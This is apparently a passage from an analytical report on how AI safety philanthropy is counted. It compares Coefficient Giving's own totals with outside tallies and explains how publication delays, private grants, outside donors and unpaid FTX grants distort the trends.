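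The grants missing from Barnes's data also seem to have gone mostly to technical work other than evaluations. He counted about $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks and $9 million for other technical work. In its review of the year, Open Philanthropy put its spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million, which leaves about $25 million for everything else. If the categories match, the database in October held three quarters of the evaluation money but little more than a third of the rest. Evaluations' share would then fall from 68% to about half. Other technical funding would have dropped from Barnes's $62.1 million in 2022 to about $25 million, a fall of about 60% instead of 83%. The categories surely don't match exactly, but his data were most likely to miss money for making AI systems safe, and his main complaint was that little money went to that work.

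The funder's own figures for technical safety differ by $4 million. The earlier figure was approximate, and the later one may categorize grants by the team that made them rather than by research subject.

The next gap, between $50 million and $63.6 million, should be AI governance and policy, which had the same tag as technical research. That difference of about $14 million seems low for a program that funded work on national policy, industry self-governance, international coordination and the training of policy staff, and that awarded $8.3 million to a single think tank in June 2025. McAleese took his data from the database within weeks of the end of the year, so he probably missed some late policy grants. This is an inference from the amounts, since neither source gives a total for policy.

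Differences in scope must account for a good part of the last and largest gap, the $104 million between McAleese's count and the funder's $168 million. The funder's figure includes field-building, and Open Philanthropy put many of those grants under its capacity-building tag. The MATS training program received $5.76 million under that tag in May and June 2024 alone. The tag also covers *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs*, a grant for events, fellowships and staff at a local AI safety group.

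Subtracting about $50 million for technical research from $168 million leaves about $118 million for security and field-building. Some of that may be grants that the funder published after January 2025 or never published, but the available figures don't separate these from grants with other tags. The gap may also be wider than it looks, because McAleese's count includes policy, while Coefficient Giving describes its total as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which leaves out policy if read literally.

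An analyst could narrow down the reasons for the gap by adding up the 2024 grants in the current fund lists. After almost two years, publication delays should explain very little, so any remaining difference would come from scope or from grants the funder has kept private.

### A tag total that exceeds the funder's figure

For 2025, Manifund's count of Coefficient Giving's grants is higher than the funder's own total. In July 2026, Manifund added up the public grants in two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and GCR Opportunities, and got about $400 million. By November the sum was $409 million. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building.

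Both can be right, because the two funds also pay for AI policy, some work on other risks, and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. The apparent changes to dates or categories on the GCR Opportunities list in September 2026 may also contribute to the difference.

The AI fund's list alone comes to $324.3 million, about $27 million less than the funder's figure of $351 million. If everything on that list fit the funder's definition, the analyst would need to count only 31% of the GCR Opportunities money to make up the difference. The true percentage is probably higher, because some of the AI fund's money went to policy.

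The lists' higher total is poor evidence that they are complete, because they can include grants that the funder didn't count and still be missing some that it did. Suppose, to use invented amounts, that $60 million of the AI fund's grants were for policy and $40 million of the other fund's grants had nothing to do with AI. Removing both would lower the lists' total from $409 million to $309 million, and the lists would then lack $42 million of the work that the funder counted.

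Using either year's comparison as a correction factor would also be a mistake. The funder's total is 2.6 times the outside count for 2024 and 0.86 times the outside count for 2025. The outsiders used different tags in the two years and collected their data at very different times relative to the end of each year.

The number of grants raises another doubt. Manifund found 226 grants in the two funds for 2025, but Coefficient Giving says its technical AI safety giving alone rose to $157 million that year, across more than 200 grants. Taken literally, these figures leave at most 25 grants for all the policy work, courses, fellowships and career support in both funds. Most likely, many entries combine several similar grants, as some of the old MATS entries did. If so, the dollar total could be complete even though the number of entries is far too low. It is also possible that many small technical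 grants are missing.

### Two checks against all catastrophic risks

Moore estimated in the Giving What We Can survey that about half of the roughly $1 billion Coefficient Giving moved in 2025, or around $500 million, went to reducing global catastrophic risks. Both AI totals should fit within that amount after adding the $65 million Coefficient Giving reports for biosecurity.

| | With the funder's AI figure ($ millions) | With the two fund lists ($ millions) |
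|---|---|---|
| AI, or the two funds | 351 | 409 |
| Biosecurity | 65 | 65 |
| Sum | 416 | 474 |
| Left over from about 500 | 84 | 26 |

The fund lists come close to the survey's figure. Moore rounded the share to the nearest five percentage points, so it could be anything from 47.5% to 52.5%, or $475 million to $525 million if the total was exactly $1 billion. Rounding could therefore explain nearly all of the $26 million difference. The $84 million difference from the funder's own AI figure is harder to attribute to rounding. AI policy would account for much of it, which supports the literal reading of Coefficient Giving's phrase. Forecasting and general work on catastrophic risks could account for some of the rest.

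This agreement is mildly reassuring about the total, but it doesn't show how much of the money was for AI. If too much of the GCR Opportunities fund were counted as AI spending, the total would stay the same, because the money would still be for catastrophic risks or for the movement that works on them.

The survey matches the funder's own totals less closely for 2024. Its rounded shares imply that Coefficient Giving spent about $140 million on all catastrophic risks that year. The funder reports $168 million for AI and $30 million for biosecurity, a total of $198 million, and the AI figure may exclude some policy spending. Correcting for rounding could raise the survey's figure to about $177 million at most, so rounding doesn't explain the whole gap. The way the survey sorted grants by cause may also contribute.

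The survey therefore probably exaggerates the growth. $500 million is more than three and a half times the survey's starting figure of $140 million, but only about two and a half times $198 million. The higher starting point fits the funder's overall size. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo*, Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025) put the money Open Philanthropy moved in 2024 at more than $600 million, so catastrophic risks would have received up to a third of it.

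### Why a grant may not appear

Coefficient Giving adds most grants to its database within a few months of making them. It sometimes waits longer so that the recipient can announce the award first. In rare cases it keeps a grant private because publicity could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective, particularly in sensitive political or legal settings.

According to the same policy, each fund's database contains the "vast majority" of its grants. This probably refers to the number of grants, and a few missing entries can hold a large share of the money. In November 2026 the AI and GCR Opportunities lists still omitted some very large awards from that year. The privacy exception may also affect some subjects more than others. AI policy is an obvious candidate because advocacy groups work in the kind of setting the funder's policy describes. However, nobody outside the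 funder can measure how much it withholds.

Some practices change the records without removing money from them. Grouping similar grants reduces the number of entries and hides the size of each award. The funder may also list contracts, such as those for publicly available research, so a total can include payments that weren't strictly grants. From 2012 until mid-2025, most grants had their own page with a short summary of the recipient's work. Analysts have less information for checking the purpose of newer grants.

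The other large omission is money from outside donors, because the old database generally covered only grants that Good Ventures paid for. Open Philanthropy estimated that outside donors provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and by 2025 the amount from them had more than doubled to over $200 million. But adding 15% to an AI total would be unwise, because much of the outside money may have had nothing to do with AI. In 2024 the funder also launched a pooled fund against lead poisoning, which raised $104 million from Good Ventures and others.

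In AI, Coefficient Giving typically advises other donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, so their grants become public only if the donors or recipients disclose them. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes a team that advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety and security.

These donors often fund work that Good Ventures doesn't, such as conservative AI policy groups that aren't a good fit for it. Policy groups also benefit from donors who suit their politics or region, such as European funders for a group that works on European policy. The old database therefore probably understated policy spending more than it understated spending on technical research.

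Many of the funder's top grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source. If Good Ventures pays 40% of such a group's budget, the grants database will show at most 40% of it. The new funds can take money from several donors, so their lists may cover more of the outside money than the old database did. They will not include gifts that a donor makes directly on the funder's advice.

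The same post allows a rough estimate of total funding. It puts philanthropic funding for climate at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimates that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. Even the lower end is more than two and a half times Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024, and about four times the $111.2 million that McAleese found across all the sources he counted.

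Either public grant records contain only a minority of the money, or Coefficient Giving used a much broader definition for this comparison than McAleese did. The post doesn't explain which grants it included, and the ratio is rounded to 20, so it is imprecise. Still, Coefficient Giving advises many donors who publish nothing, so it may know of gifts that no outsider could count.

### How delay creates a false decline

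A publishing delay affects the newest year far more than the years before it. The table shows this for a hypothetical funder that gave $120 million in 2024, spreads its grants evenly over each year and publishes them four months late. An analyst who downloads the funder's list on 31 December 2025 gets all the grants from 2024 but only those made up to the end of August 2025.

| True giving in 2025 ($ millions) | Amount listed ($ millions) | True change | Apparent change |
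|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | None | 33% fall |
| 180 | 120 | 50% rise | None |
| 240 | 160 | 100% rise | 33% rise |

In each case the analyst misses a third of the latest year's giving. A funder that gave the same amount as the year before therefore appears to have cut its giving by a third, and one that raised its giving by half appears not to have changed it.

This problem affected Rubens's yearly series in November 2025, when the series seemed to show effective altruist grantmaking in decline. A commenter warned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, but took the estimate from another forum thread and gave no calculation. It therefore isn't clear whether this meant half of the grants already made or half of the total expected for the year, which would include grants not yet awarded.

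The estimate of up to half is plausible. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That is about a tenth of the funder's AI total for the year. If the award took the usual few months to appear, a copy of the list downloaded at the end of December would not include it.

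Outside databases can add gaps of their own. Foerster's database, for example, briefly showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025. An analyst using only that site could not have known whether grants had been entered late, a script had broken, or giving had paused.

The simplest remedy for late entries is to wait. If most entries appear within a few months, a count for 2025 made in the summer of 2026 should miss much less than one made that January. Analysts who can't wait can drop the incomplete months and scale up the total from the rest, but this assumes the funder gives at a steady pace.

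A better method is to keep dated copies of the list and compare each year's total at the same point in time after the year began. Suppose the list showed $60 million for 2024 at the end of that year and $100 million once all the 2024 grants had been added. If it shows $90 million for 2025 at the end of 2025, the analyst can estimate a final total of $150 million. This works only if the publishing delay stays the same, which it may not have done in 2025, when the funder changed its whole publishing system.

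### Grants recorded but never paid

Grant databases can also overstate giving. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and their colleagues, opened in February 2022 and closed that November when the exchange went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses the fund's database to estimate that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. McAleese warns that this figure could be too high if the fund never paid out many of the grants.

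Recipients also had to return many of the donations they received after 11 August 2022 as part of the bankruptcy. McAleese therefore left out everything dated after 1 August. This excludes most of the money that recipients had to return, but not earlier grants that the fund promised and never paid. His figure for February to June is about $20 million, so some $12 million of the total dates from July or the start of August. These later grants were perhaps the most likely to be unpaid when the fund closed, particularly if the money was due in instalments.

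The fund's original website and database are gone, and the surviving copies list the grants it announced but not which ones later fell through. To find out, someone would have to ask the recipients, starting with the largest awards, such as $5 million to Ought for its research tool Elicit and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for research on alignment theory.

How to treat a returned grant depends on what the total measures. A total of commitments for 2022 can reasonably include it, since the fund did promise the money. A total of payments should subtract the amount returned. A total of spending should include the grant only if the recipient had already spent the money, for example on salaries, and repaid it from other funds.

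If another donor took over a project after FTX collapsed, adding FTX's commitment to the new donor's also counts the same budget twice.

Leaving unpaid grants in the total also exaggerates the fall after 2022. The field lost FTX's money, but it lost less than $32 million if part of that sum was never paid. A series that ends with a recent year could contain both this error and the one from late publication. Together they make the decline look steeper, because unpaid grants make the earlier year too high and missing entries make the latest year too low.

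### Counting grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving's expectations for its 2026 AI giving rose quickly. In March its chief executive wrote in the annual letter that this giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because some teams would put their time into starting organisations that could absorb more money later. By May its AI teams expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, plus more from the other donors they advise. In September Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, roughly three times the 2025 amount.

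Statements about the whole organisation are less consistent. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes. In the same interview, the chief executive said that it had already spent more than twice as much as in the whole of 2025. Since it directed over $1 billion in 2025, its spending would have exceeded $2 billion by the end of August. He may have been describing the pace of giving, or counting commitments that the yearly forecast treats differently. Until his meaning is clear, the remark isn't a reliable basis for calculating a total.

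The grants are also spread very unevenly over the year. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million of the $1 billion expected for the year. Suppose that the year's total is exactly $1 billion and the other 11 months are equal, at about $59 million each. An analyst with complete data who scaled up the grants from January to July would predict $707 million for the year, which is nearly 30% too low. Adding August and scaling up again would raise the prediction to about $1.15 billion, which is about 15% too high.

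A few awards cause much of this. Most of the funder's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. This grant is slightly more than the funder gave to technical AI safety in all of 2025.

Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Counting grants by award date adds $138 million to the total for these two awards, but they fund only about $58 million of work a year.

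The public grant lists are far from complete. At the start of November 2026, the AI and GCR Opportunities funds together listed $286.9 million in grants for the year, which is $65 million less than the funder had committed to AI work in August alone. Scaling that up from ten months to twelve gives $344 million. An analyst who compared this with the $409 million listed for 2025 would report a 16% fall, even though the funder expected its AI giving to almost triple in 2026.
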